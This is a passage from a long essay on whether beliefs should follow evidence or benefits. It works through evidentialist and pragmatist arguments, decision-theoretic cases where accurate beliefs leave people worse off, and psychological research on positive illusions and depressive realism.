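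Kelly admits that he has no full account of when a belief is based on a reason, and no confident explanation of why a belief can't be based on a benefit. He suggests that this limit is part of what makes a state of mind a belief. A pragmatist could object that this comes close to assuming what he wants to prove, and Kelly himself claims only to have shifted the burden of argument.

The case for pragmatism starts from how people judge actions, which is largely by their expected consequences. People can assess the consequences of beliefs in the same way, so it seems arbitrary to ignore them. Kelly accepts that evidentialists need to explain why they treat beliefs differently. He quotes the philosopher Richard Foley, who holds that it can be rational, all things considered, to believe something that is not epistemically rational.

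The view that a belief's benefits are no reason to hold it seems hardest to accept when lives depend on the belief. Suppose a tyrant with a perfect lie detector will kill a million people unless a prisoner comes to believe that the number of stars is even. It sounds absurd to say that the prisoner has no reason at all to believe this, especially to someone whose chief aim is to prevent deaths.

Kelly replies to the comparison by arguing that belief is not a special exception. Suppose someone meets a dangerous animal of a kind that attacks when it smells fear. She would be safer if she weren't afraid, but her fear still fits the danger. Regret works similarly. A man who keeps wasting opportunities might benefit from regretting the last one more, but a friend who wanted him to regret it would describe what he had lost, not the benefits of regret. If Kelly is right about these cases, belief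 resembles fear and regret more than it resembles action. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, likewise argues from differences between the norms for action and the norms for belief. These arguments don't yet settle what the prisoner should do about the million lives.

### Are the rules of evidence only means to an end?

Some philosophers, called epistemic instrumentalists, think people should follow the evidence because doing so is useful. Willoughby, who defends the view, says that people should respect their evidence because it will help them achieve valuable ends. Part of the view's appeal is that instrumentalists don't need to posit a separate kind of fact about what people ought to believe.

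*In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (Cowie, 2014) adds an argument from coincidence. Believing in line with the evidence is useful, and there are also reasons to do it. If those reasons had nothing to do with the usefulness, it would be an implausible coincidence that the two go together. An opponent could answer that evidence leads people to the truth, and that truth is useful. This explains why following the evidence is useful, but it leaves open why anyone should have a reason to be accurate apart from that usefulness.

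The standard objection to instrumentalism is that it provides too few reasons. Suppose a woman with no interest in football overhears two well-informed strangers on a train say that a player has moved to a club in Turin. None of her aims depends on where he plays, but she would still reason badly if she concluded that he had moved to Lisbon. Evidence seems to give people reasons for belief even on matters they don't care about. Kelly pressed this objection in a 2003 article. Cowie's coincidence doesn't answer it directly, since the woman's evidence is of no use to her, but it does leave Kelly with something to explain in the many cases where evidence is useful.

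An instrumentalist could reply, in line with Clifford's remarks on credulity, that the habit of following evidence is useful even when a particular belief isn't. But this gives the woman a reason to keep up the habit, which is not quite a reason to believe that the player is in Turin. It also protects accuracy least when the stakes are highest, since a belief that would save a million lives might be worth weakening a good habit for, though a belief about a footballer would not.

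### Trading one truth for many

Similar bargains are possible even for someone who cares only about having true beliefs. Suppose a health minister will give the epidemiologist ten years of hospital records if she sincerely believes that his country has never missed an outbreak, and he can always tell when someone is pretending. Her evidence suggests that it has missed at least one, but the records would let her correct a thousand other beliefs.

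If epistemic rationality meant having as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible, she ought to believe the minister. But he is bribing her with truths, and his offer has no bearing on whether the country ever missed an outbreak. Valuing accuracy could mean wanting each belief to fit its own evidence or wanting the most accurate set of beliefs overall, and here the two conflict. An evidentialist can admit that the records are worth having and still deny that they support the minister's claim.

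Kelly points out that a person can influence her beliefs without ever holding an irrational one. She can investigate further when the evidence supports an unwelcome conclusion, and leave the welcome conclusions alone. Of ten unwelcome conclusions, perhaps two will turn out to be mistaken, and she will drop them. She doesn't check the welcome ones, so she keeps any that are mistaken. Over time her beliefs become more agreeable, although at every moment she believes only what her evidence supports.

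This won't reliably get the epidemiologist to 40%. The credences she might end up with have to average out at her present 10%, so the chance that new evidence will take her to 40% is at most one in four. It is that high only if she would otherwise become certain that the system will fail (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 0% = 10%). Her better option is to do what Feldman does with the lights. If she signs up more hospitals and hires better engineers until the chance of success is 40%, she can believe it without bias.

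### What other people think she should believe

Outside philosophy, many people approve of biased beliefs. The psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo review experiments on this in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*. In the earliest, participants read about characters who were wondering whether they would win an essay contest or succeed in business. Participants chose what each character should think on a nine-point scale from extremely pessimistic to extremely optimistic, with "accurate" in the middle, and they tended to choose optimism. But they may have meant only that the characters should stay cheerful, which doesn't require a false estimate.

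Later experiments avoided this ambiguity. In one, a doctor tells a character that their spouse has a low chance of recovering from an illness, and the character knows that staying optimistic would make the spouse's coming months happier. Participants said what the character would believe on the evidence alone, and then what the character ought to believe. They thought the character ought to be more hopeful than the evidence supported, whereas an evidentialist would give the same answer to both questions.

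In another story, a newlywed man's evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce. Some participants read that he put the chance at 70%, and others that he put it at 0%. Although most had agreed that his evidence favoured divorce, participants judged the 0% belief morally better and more justified. They also agreed more strongly that he had sufficient evidence when he believed 0%. A consistent pragmatist would say that his evidence was poor but the benefits made up for it. These participants seem to have let their approval of the belief affect how they saw the evidence, so their answers support pragmatism less than they might appear to.

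The experiment closest to the epidemiologist's case was about small businesses. Participants thought that someone deciding whether to open one should judge its chances accurately, but that someone who had already opened one should be overconfident. They apparently wanted accuracy for making the choice and confidence for carrying it out, but owners have to keep making choices after they open, such as whether to borrow more or close down. The epidemiologist might likewise have to give the foundation accurate advice the day after giving recruits a rousing talk.

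### Reasons to cause a belief

Kelly follows the philosopher Eugene Mills in judging a belief separately from the actions that produce it. He says that it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. Evidentialists can therefore say that the tyrant's prisoner has an overwhelming reason to find a hypnotist who can convince him that the number of stars is even, and that his belief will still be irrational if the hypnosis works. A pragmatist would say that the million lives are also a reason for the belief itself, but would agree that he should find the hypnotist.

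They can agree about the epidemiologist too. Reading only about successful projects and skipping the lunch with her colleague are both actions, and she can weigh their consequences as she would for any other action. Evidentialism alone is therefore compatible with her giving herself a bias, if she can. It implies only that the benefits wouldn't make the biased belief rational.

Kelly's story of the despot also suggests a practical danger. The convert went on believing after belief had become harmful, because her belief had never rested on its benefits. If the epidemiologist talked herself into 40% to recruit a team, she might well still believe it after hiring them, and when the foundation asked for her advice. She would need to weigh the harm this could do later while she still put the chance at 10%, because afterwards she would use the 40% to judge whether the bias had been worth it.

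## When can a more accurate belief leave an agent worse off?

To weigh that harm, the epidemiologist has to know how a false belief could help her. According to Good's theorem, she can't expect worse results from using free evidence if certain conditions hold. Each condition can fail in ordinary life, and an accurate belief may then leave her worse off. Even then, she may not need an inaccurate belief, because she might do as well by committing herself in advance, forming a habit, or not looking at the evidence.

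### When confidence changes the odds

Good's proof assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the chance of success. Suppose a violinist is deciding whether to enter a competition, and she plays better when she expects to win. If c is her credence that she will win, her true chance is

chance = 0.3 + 0.4c

A credence is calibrated when it equals the chance it produces. Here that means c = 0.3 + 0.4c, so the only calibrated credence is 0.5. If her credence were 0.9, her chance would be 0.66. She would overestimate her chance by 24 points, but she would play better than with a calibrated credence.

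Suppose winning is worth 1 to her and losing is worth −1.5, so entering is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is above 0.6. With a calibrated credence, she expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 from entering, so she stays at home. With a credence of 0.9, she enters and gains 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 1.5 = 0.15 on average, so a friend who talked her down to an accurate estimate would leave her worse off.

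If the penalty for losing is 3, entering is worthwhile only when her chance of winning is above 0.75. Her chance is only 0.7 even if she is certain she will win. At a credence of 0.9 she will enter anyway, and lose 0.36 on average.

| Credence | True chance | Average result if losing costs 1.5 | Average result if losing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (stays at home) | 0 (stays at home) |
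| 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.10 (enters) | 0 (stays at home) |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | +0.15 (enters) | −0.36 (enters) |

Mild overconfidence can leave the agent worse off than either calibration or strong overconfidence. When the payoff for losing is −1.5, a credence between 0.6 and 0.75 is high enough to make her enter but too low to make her play well enough.

To keep her advantage, she also has to stay ignorant either of how her confidence affects her playing or of how confident she is. If she knows the formula and notices that her credence is 0.9, she will realise that her chance is 0.66. Once she believes that, her chance falls to 0.564, and once she believes that, it falls to about 0.526, and so on towards 0.5.

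Whether she needs the false belief depends on why confidence helps. If it makes her practise more, she could hire a teacher to make her practise as hard as an optimist would. She could then correctly believe that her chance was 0.66, and she would gain the same 0.15, less the teacher's fees. If confidence stops her hands from trembling, breathing exercises might do that too.

### When hope needs no bias

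William James described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. Suppose that if his credence that he will succeed is at least 0.5, his legs are steady and he has a 90% chance of making the leap. If his credence is lower, he trembles and has a 20% chance.

This climber has two calibrated credences, because his chance of success would be 90% if he were 90% confident and 20% if he were 20% confident. Measuring the gap won't tell him which to adopt, since his chance depends partly on how confident he is. The violinist had only one calibrated credence because her chance rose by less than half as much as her confidence. Two are possible only if the chance rises faster than the credence over some range, as it does when the climber's legs stop shaking.

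The climber therefore has a good reason to become confident, and if he manages it he won't be biased. But if his confidence only reaches 40%, he still trembles and has a 20% chance of success, so he has become biased without improving his chances. He also has to be right about how much confidence would steady his legs. If it would raise his chance only to 60%, he can be calibrated at 60% confidence, but not at 90%.

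*In[]cautious defense of bias*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that whole societies may have beliefs like this. It proposes looking for beliefs that are false now but would become true if enough people held them, and would leave everyone better off. One example is the belief that people are generally altruistic. The first people to adopt such a belief would be biased, but later ones might not be.

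The epidemiologist would be in the climber's position only if believing in a 40% chance made the chance 40%. If her enthusiasm would bring in enough good recruits to raise the chance from 10% to 14%, she would still be overestimating it by 26 points, and her case would be closer to the violinist's.

### When other people respond

Another of Good's conditions is that nobody else changes their behaviour because the agent has looked at the evidence. London and Mohseni credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that other people's responses to information can leave people worse off.

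Suppose a flood will destroy the harvest of one of two farmers, and neither knows which. Each values a full harvest at 10, half a harvest at 8, and nothing at 0. If they agree to share whatever survives, each gets 8. But if someone publishes a free and accurate flood map before they sign, the farmer whose land is safe will refuse to share. Before seeing the map, each farmer has an equal chance of ending up with 10 or 0, for an expected value of 5. The map therefore makes both farmers' beliefs more accurate but leaves each 3 worse off in expectation. They can avoid this loss without believing anything false by signing the agreement before they look at the map.

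The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes a more extreme case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him entirely irrational, and reels about the room saying, “Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them.” When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks the robber to continue. The robber can now do nothing to make him open the safe.

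The man is safer because he is irrational and the robber can see it. But the drug doesn't have to give him any false beliefs. He still knows that he loves his children and that torture hurts. He just no longer tends to act on that knowledge in the usual way. A safe with a time lock that nobody can open before morning would also make the threats useless, as long as the robber believed the notice on the door. Not knowing the combination would work too, and the man would then be protected by knowing less, without being wrong about anything. Either would be safer than the drug, since a man who has taken it can't be relied on to call the police or keep his children away from the window.

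Some dispositions can also help people make agreements. Parfit (2001) discusses David Gauthier's argument that people do better if they really are trustworthy, because they can't always hide their intentions when they negotiate. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep a promise even when one knows it will leave one worse off. Parfit replies that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it, much as Kelly holds that it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. Parfit also notes that different dispositions can be useful at different times.

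Whichever of them is right, a negotiator can be trustworthy without believing that keeping every promise will benefit her, as long as other people can recognise her habit of keeping promises. The epidemiologist could likewise tell recruits that the chance is 10% and that she will stay for ten years anyway. Some of them may still prefer a leader who thinks the chance is 40%, and her honesty would make those recruits harder to win over.

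### When the will is weak

Good also assumed that the agent will choose the act that is best by her new credences and her present aims. But people who plan to start work on Monday often have different aims by Monday. *Optimal Expectations*, by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, cites two models of people whose preferences change over time in this way. In the first, by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000), a person may do best to ignore information strategically. In the second, by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002), she may do best to distort her beliefs. Bénabou and Tirole treat a person as a series of selves with imperfect memories, whose actions are signals to later selves.

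A simpler example shows how both can happen. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and will certainly fail if she doesn't revise. On Sunday, she puts the burden of revising on Monday at 4, so she wants to revise if it would give her more than a 40% chance of passing. On Monday, the burden feels like 8, so she will revise only if her chance is above 80%.

If she revises, her chance of success is either 70% or 95%, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she doesn't find out which, she puts it at 82.5% and revises. If a tutor tells her for free that it is 95%, she also revises. But if he tells her it is 70%, she gives up, even though on Sunday she valued revising with a 70% chance at 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. She has a one-half chance of hearing this, so asking the tutor lowers her expected value by 1.5. She would do better not to ask, which doesn't require her to believe anything false.

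If she already knows her chance is 70%, it is too late to avoid finding out. A false belief that it was 85% would get her to revise and gain her the 3. But she could also give a friend a deposit worth 2 to her, which she would lose if she didn't revise. On Monday, revising would feel like 7 − 8 = −1 and not revising like −2, so she would revise and get her deposit back.

The deposit also leaves her free to respond to news. If the exam board changed the syllabus and cut her chance to 10%, revising would feel like −7, so she would give up the deposit and stop. Stopping would also be right by Sunday's standards, because revising would be worth −3. Someone who had talked herself into false optimism might explain away the new syllabus and keep revising.

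The epidemiologist's colleague, who drifts into easier projects, has a similar problem. He could promise a funder a draft of the hospital plan by a fixed date and still give the pandemic a 3% chance. But commitments don't always work. The funder might accept excuses, or the colleague might not notice that he is drifting until he has already dropped the plan.

### When the belief itself is pleasant

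In all these cases, the belief matters because of how people act on it. Brunnermeier and Parker study people who also care how a belief feels, because they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Their main result is that a small optimistic bias has a first-order effect on this enjoyment but makes decisions worse by only a second-order amount.

Suppose a farmer is deciding what share, a, of a field to plant with a new crop. She earns 10,000a in a good summer and nothing in a bad one. Planting costs her 5,000a², because she has to use worse and worse soil. The chance of a good summer is 40%. If she believes it is q, she maximises her expected profit by planting a = q. With an accurate belief, she plants 40% of the field and expects a profit of 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 − 5,000 × 0.4² = 800.

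Now let her believe 0.4 + b, where b is her bias. She plants that share of the field, and her true expected profit is

10,000 × 0.4 × (0.4 + b) − 5,000 × (0.4 + b)² = 800 − 5,000b²

The linear terms in b cancel, so the loss depends only on b squared. But the profit she looks forward to is 5,000 × (0.4 + b)², and when b is small, this increases roughly in proportion to b. Suppose she values looking forward to a profit a fifth as much as receiving it.

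| Bias | Extra pleasure | Lost profit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.1 | 0.5 | +7.6 |
| 10 points | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| 20 points | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 30 points | 330 | 450 | −120 |

The best bias for her is 10 points. The same reasoning works in general. Let V(b) be the true expected value of the act that someone with bias b chooses. The act chosen without bias is the best one, so V is at its maximum when b is zero, and a smooth curve is flat at its maximum. The loss from a small bias is therefore about kb² for some number k. The extra pleasure is about gb, where g is how quickly the pleasure increases as the belief becomes rosier. Halving a small bias halves the extra pleasure but divides the loss by four, so if g is positive, the extra pleasure is larger than the loss whenever b is small enough.

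The best bias can be large. In an example from Brunnermeier and Parker, everyone in a market has the beliefs that are best for them, and an asset has a 75% chance of paying well. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors believe the chance is 82%, and they buy the asset. The other 22% believe it is only 38%, and they bet against it. Both groups are overoptimistic about their own bets.

The model also doesn't support the idea that the epidemiologist would recruit better or work harder at 40%. In the model, the only benefit of a biased belief is the pleasure of anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker say that there is no reason to distort beliefs in order to change actions, and that any resulting change in actions reduces well-being.

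The best bias also shrinks as the consequences for other people grow. If the field fed a town, so that the harvest mattered a hundred times as much while the farmer's pleasure stayed the same, her best bias would fall from 10 points to less than a tenth of a point. The argument also applies only to choices that vary smoothly, like how much of a field to plant. The official, whose only choice was whether to pay for a precaution, lost nothing from a small bias but lost 5.5 as soon as his estimate fell below the threshold.

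Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that people start with optimistic beliefs and think harder when mistakes would do more harm, which makes their beliefs more accurate. In experiments Yudkowsky described, large payments often failed to remove biases, which suggests that thinking harder may not be enough. Brunnermeier and Parker also treat the whole process as unconscious. They are trying to explain why people might have optimistic biases, and someone who knew she was choosing her bias by their formula could work out the true probability.

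The farmer might get most of the pleasure without the loss. She could decide how much to plant while her estimate was accurate, sign a contract for that much seed, and then let herself expect a wonderful harvest. Daydreaming about the harvest might also be nearly as pleasant as expecting it. If she does come to expect it, though, she has to be careful with later decisions that depend on the harvest, such as whether to take a bank loan in May.

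### When people can't use the evidence properly

Good's proof also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each claim and updates it correctly. Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and who learns the patient's address. She knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but she has no idea which.

Suppose that 10% of such patients have tuberculosis, 90% have flu, and mistaking one for the other is equally bad either way. If she ignores the address, she will diagnose flu and be wrong 10% of the time. But if she considers every possible relation between addresses and diseases, the chance of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever address she hears. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. If she then tries to make the worst case as good as possible, she will pick a diagnosis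 at random and be wrong half the time.

This could be an argument for ignoring the address or against her way of making decisions. Grünwald and Halpern think ignoring it is reasonable. They report that Teddy Seidenfeld found that someone using her decision rule would pay not to receive information, and took that as a sign that the rule is flawed. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) take a more moderate position, preferring theories that permit people to avoid free evidence to theories that require them to avoid it.

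In Grünwald and Halpern's other example, which doesn't involve a range of probabilities, two diseases are equally common, and a symptom unrelated to either appears in half of all patients. Wrongly diagnosing the first disease results in a loss of 1, and wrongly diagnosing the second results in a loss of 1.4. A doctor who ignores the symptom always diagnoses the first disease and loses 0.5 per patient on average. Another doctor starts with a standard "ignorant" prior, which treats every possible relation between symptom and disease as equally likely, and updates it correctly on four earlier patients. About 35% of the time, chance patterns among them lead her to diagnose the second disease, so her average loss is about 14% higher than the first doctor's.

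That is an extra loss of only 0.07. If the symptom had been a perfect sign of the disease, the doctor who used it would have been right every time, and the doctor who ignored it would still have lost 0.5. So ignoring the symptom is attractive mainly to someone who wants to guard against the worst case. Grünwald and Halpern also suggest a better prior, which gives a 50% chance that the symptom and the disease are unconnected. A doctor who used this prior would be slower to see patterns in four patients, and she wouldn't have to ignore anything.

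Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that free evidence can hurt even people who update by the usual rule. Suppose a woman is about to look at a wall. She is 99% confident that it is red and 1% confident that it is white under a red light, which would look the same. If she treats "the wall is red" as part of her evidence after looking, her credence that it is red will rise to 100% whatever colour it is.

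Now she has to choose between two bets. One pays 1 if the wall is red and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 0.995 whatever the colour. Before looking, she values the first at 0.99 and prefers the second. After looking, she will value the first at 1 and prefer it. By her present credences, looking would lower her expected payoff by 0.005, even though looking is free.

Das has another example, in which her evidence is always true, to answer the possible objection that her mistake is to count something false as evidence when the wall is white. The wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. She is 99% confident that it is both, and thinks there is a 0.5% chance that only her eyes mislead her and a 0.5% chance that only her nose does. If the wall is white sandalwood, she learns from its smell that it is sandalwood, but can't tell that her eyes have misled her. That rules out red wood with perfume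 on it, so her credence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises to about 99.5%. Her credence rises by the same amount if her nose misleads her, and to 100% if neither does. She can therefore predict that she will become more confident whatever happens.

Das proves that if a way of updating is certain to raise someone's credence in a claim, there is some choice for which she should expect to do worse by looking first. The proof is sound, but whether rational people can be in this position depends on what counts as evidence. If the woman learns only that the wall looks red, which she already expected, her credence stays at 99% and she loses nothing. Das replies that such a narrow view of evidence leads to scepticism about the external world. Someone could accept that point about perception and still be cautious about a wall's colour when she has reason to suspect trick lighting.

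In either case, the woman can take the second bet before she goes in, so she doesn't need a false belief. The epidemiologist can use the same test on her plan to read only about successful projects. If she knows that the reading will make her more confident whatever it contains, and that she won't allow for how she chose it, she should decide what to tell the foundation before she starts reading.

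### When looking costs something, and when the sources differ

Most evidence takes time to gather. Halpern, Pass and Seeman show in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2018) that this can make it rational to rely on first impressions. In their model, someone has to guess which of two equally likely answers is right. She can read as many reports as she likes, but each is right only somewhat more than half the time, and reading each one reduces her payoff.

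Suppose an agent wins a prize for guessing correctly between two answers, and each report she reads is right 70% of the time and costs a tenth of the prize. The first report raises her chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 70%, so it is worth reading. A second report alone can't improve her chance, because she would keep the same guess if it agreed with the first and be back to 50% if it didn't. Reading a third when the first two disagree would raise her overall chance to 78.4%, but the extra 1.42 reports she would read on average would cost 14.2% of the prize for a gain of 8.4 points. So she should read one report and ignore the rest. Two people whose first reports disagree may then go on disagreeing, however many more reports come out. Each can still have an accurate credence of 70%, and they become biased only if they forget how little they have read.

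In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that confirmation bias can help people find the truth. The term usually means favouring information that agrees with what one already believes. They study only one form, choosing sources that are close to one's current view. Once a source has answered, the person updates correctly.

In their model, someone has to decide between two hypotheses and can consult any of a range of sources, each of which answers yes or no. An angle θ represents each source, and another angle, θₖ, represents each hypothesis. If hypothesis k is true, the chance that the source answers yes is

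cos²(½(θ − θₖ))

They prove that if the person thinks the hypotheses equally likely, the source that minimises her chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis is neutral between them. As she becomes more confident in one hypothesis, the best source moves closer to it. If she always chooses the best source, she needs to remember only the last answer, and her chance of error falls exponentially as she consults more sources. With the angles in their example and hypotheses that start out equally likely, it falls from about 31% after one source to 5% after ten.

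They compare this with a person who can use only one source and whose chance of error falls very slowly. But that source is weak. It answers yes 58% of the time if one hypothesis is true and 47% if the other is. A fairer comparison would be with someone who consults the neutral source every time. By the same model, her chance of error after ten answers would be about 11%, which is twice as high as with the best choices but a much smaller difference than the original comparison suggests.

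The proof also needs some unusual assumptions. Brody and colleagues use the mathematics of quantum probability, in which two sources may have no joint probability distribution, so the order in which someone consults them can change the conclusion. They argue that human judgement often works this way, but don't test whether people choose sources the way the model implies they should. They also assume that no sources are trying to deceive anyone, and warn that confirmation bias can be harmful if any are.

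The kind of source they recommend can also refute a person's favoured hypothesis, unlike a friendly newspaper. By their formula, a source exactly at that hypothesis will always give a yes if the hypothesis is true, because cos²(0) = 1, so a no would rule it out. With the angles in their illustration, a person who is wrong will get that no about 15% of the time. The epidemiologist's stack of success stories could not refute her view, because every story in it would be favourable whether or not her own system was going to work.

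## Do people with hopeful illusions do better?

The violinist who plays better when she expects to win is a made-up example with made-up numbers. To find out whether real people benefit from such beliefs, psychologists have mostly studied whether people who think too well of themselves or their future are happier, better liked or more persistent than others.

Much of this research goes back to *Illusion and Well-Being*, by Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown (1988). At the time, the dominant view in psychology was that mentally healthy people see themselves and the world accurately. The paper reviewed evidence that most people overrate their own qualities, overestimate how much they control, and are too optimistic about their future. In one study, students who did a task in a group rated themselves more favourably on qualities such as warmth than observers rated them. People think they have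 more control over a dice roll when they throw the dice themselves than when someone else does. Most people think they are more likely than their peers to get a good salary and less likely to fall ill.

Surveys of this last kind show that illusions are common, but not who has them. If 80 out of 100 students expect to earn more than the group's median salary, at least 30 of them are wrong, but nobody can yet say which ones. To test whether illusions help, researchers have to find the mistaken people and compare them with the others.

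Taylor and Brown argued that illusions help people be happy, care about others and do productive work. They admitted that the evidence on happiness was largely correlational. People who think highly of themselves report being happier, but perhaps being happy makes them think highly of themselves. A 1982 experiment they cite does support a causal effect. The researchers made participants succeed or fail at a laboratory task, and led some to attribute the result to themselves and others to the task. Participants who took credit for a success were in a better mood afterwards, and those who blamed the task for a failure felt less bad. But because the researchers had decided who would fail, the comforting explanation for a failure was also the more accurate one.

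The epidemiologist wants her illusion for the sake of her work, so evidence about persistence matters more to her than evidence about mood. According to Taylor and Brown, people who think well of themselves work harder and longer, and so do people who expect to succeed. They suggest that illusions can be self-fulfilling in this way, and will lead to success more often than giving up early will. Some of the studies they cite measured how confident people were, but not whether they were overconfident. In a series of studies from 1985, people with a strong desire for control persisted longer at a challenging task, but their aspirations were also more realistic than other people's. Persistence can also do harm when a task is impossible. If nobody can build the detection system, for example, the epidemiologist will lose more years by persisting. Taylor and Brown acknowledge this kind of harm in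 a footnote, and add that studies conflict on whether people with high self-esteem are slower or quicker to stop when a task is impossible.

*Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health* (Colvin and Block, 1994) examined the argument and evidence for all three illusions, along with more recent studies, and concluded that the benefit to mental health "remains unproven". In *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994), Taylor and Brown replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common illusions are, and had mistaken them for the case that illusions do people good, which came in the next part of their original article. That complaint may be fair, but Taylor and Brown had also admitted in that next part that the evidence was largely correlational.

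### Self-ratings and other people's ratings

Psychologists usually measure happiness by asking people how happy they are. Suppose a man gives himself nine out of ten for anything flattering, including leadership and happiness, though his colleagues would give him six for leadership. A researcher who compares the two answers will find an illusion and an apparent benefit, but both may only reflect his habit of giving himself high scores.

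In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2018), Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues tried to get around this problem with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They looked at how self-enhancement, or maintaining an unrealistically positive view of oneself, relates to several measures of well-being. The meta-analysis used published studies of adults, excluding psychiatric patients, and covered 299 samples and 126,916 people.

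| Measure of well-being | Correlation with self-enhancement | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own ratings | 0.18 | 237 | 117,141 |
| People's own ratings, in studies that checked self-views against tests or other people's opinions | 0.20 | 25 | 5,589 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.12 | 29 | 4,760 |
| Ratings by mental health experts only | 0.25 | 6 | 681 |
| Later well-being, allowing for well-being at the start | 0.14 | 10 | 1,432 |

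A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they have a perfect one, with both rising together. The last figure is a regression coefficient, which means something similar here. These effects are small. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means that someone in the upper half for self-enhancement has about a 56% chance of being in the upper half for well-being, compared with 50% if there were no connection. For a correlation of 0.12, the chance is 54%.

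Ratings by other people are the best check on the man who ticks nines, because his friends don't share his habit. But these ratings can introduce a different error. Suppose two women both give themselves seven for leadership, while the first woman's friends give her eight and the second woman's friends give her five. If a researcher subtracts the friends' rating from the woman's own, the first woman scores −1 for self-enhancement and the second scores +2. People who think well of someone tend to rate her highly on everything, so the second woman's friends will probably also rate her as less happy. Self-enhancement will then appear to make people unhappy, although the two women think equally well of themselves. Dufner and colleagues found three studies that used this method, with an average correlation of −0.17, and excluded them from the 0.12 figure.

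The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reviewed the studies that used other people's ratings on his blog, Replication Index, and was not persuaded. Many of them measured self-enhancement with questionnaires meant to detect people who give saintly answers, but someone who truthfully says she never gossips may also score as self-enhancing. In two other studies, people who had just met rated each other. Self-enhancement correlated with these ratings at about 0.35 at first, but at −0.11 and −0.22 on a later occasion.

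Most of the studies were also too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12, a researcher needs about 540 people. *Portrait of the Self-Enhancer*, by Taylor and colleagues (2003), had 92 participants, and friends rated only 55 of them. Schimmack points out that it found no significant link between self-enhancement and the friends' ratings of mental health. The one study he considers large enough had 900 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 or 0.08, depending on the measure. His own list includes another study with more than 540 people, in which roommates rated 602 participants and the correlation was 0.02.

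Schimmack and Hyunji Kim then studied 458 students and both parents of each. They estimated how much each person flattered themselves when describing their own personality, and compared this with the three family members' shared view of that person's well-being. They found no significant link, although people who flattered themselves did rate their own well-being higher. A large benefit is hard to reconcile with these results, but a small one is still plausible, particularly given the experts' ratings. The study could have missed it, since even a simple correlation of 0.12 would reach significance in a sample of that size only about three times in four, and relatives may miss contentment that a person doesn't show.

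The ten studies that followed people over time are the best evidence in the review that self-enhancement causes well-being. They adjust for how people felt at the start, so the result isn't just that happy people overrate themselves. But a questionnaire measures initial well-being only roughly, so a high opinion of oneself may be a sign of happiness that the questionnaire missed.

Even if the correlation is causal, the benefit may come from thinking well of oneself rather than from being wrong. Suppose people are happier the more intelligent they think they are, whether or not they are right. A woman of average intelligence who thinks she is brilliant will then be happier than one who knows she is average, and this will appear as a benefit of illusion in a study that compares people of equal ability. But a woman who is brilliant and knows it will be just as happy. The average woman would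 still have a motive to overrate herself, but she would have the same motive to get better at something and be proud of that.

The meta-analysis gives little support to Taylor and Brown's idea that illusions might be especially useful to people under threat. In 19 samples of people in adverse circumstances, such as illness or unemployment, the correlation was 0.16, about the same as for everyone else. In a second paper from 2003, Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that falsely positive views of one's own illness foster health and longevity. Longevity is in one way a better measure than happiness, because people can't overrate it on a questionnaire. But patients who feel stronger have some reason to be hopeful, and a researcher who doesn't know each patient's true prognosis may mistake well-founded hope for an illusion.

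### Are depressed people more realistic?

Taylor and Brown also argued that people who lack these illusions tend to be mildly depressed or low in self-esteem. *Moderately More Than You Wanted To Know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a well-known source for this idea, a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Undergraduates had a button that might or might not affect whether a light came on. Depressed students were fairly good at judging how much influence it had, while the other students tended to overestimate their control. Psychologists call this depressive realism. It is unwelcome to people who recommend accuracy, because it seems to link accuracy with depression.

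A person can look realistic in such an experiment by being pessimistic. Suppose one student always guesses 20 points too low, though never below zero, and another always guesses 20 points too high. If the button does nothing, the first student says 0% and is right, while the second says 20%. If the button gives them 50% control, they say 30% and 70%, and are equally wrong. So to separate realism from pessimism, researchers have to test people in situations where they do have control.

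Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested the theory of depressive realism again in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. They found no evidence for it. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, and in the other, symptoms didn't predict any particular bias. In a Disabled World article, Don Moore says the idea appeals to many people but the evidence doesn't support it.

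According to InsideHook, people disagree about whether this was a direct replication of the 1979 experiment, so the original result may still hold under its original conditions. But if depressive realism appears only under those conditions, it gives the epidemiologist little reason to fear that an accurate estimate of 10% will make her depressed. The new result doesn't show that illusions are useless, either. In the sample where an illusion of control was linked to depressive symptoms, though, the more depressed people had the illusion.

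### Confidence in one's manner and confidence in the odds

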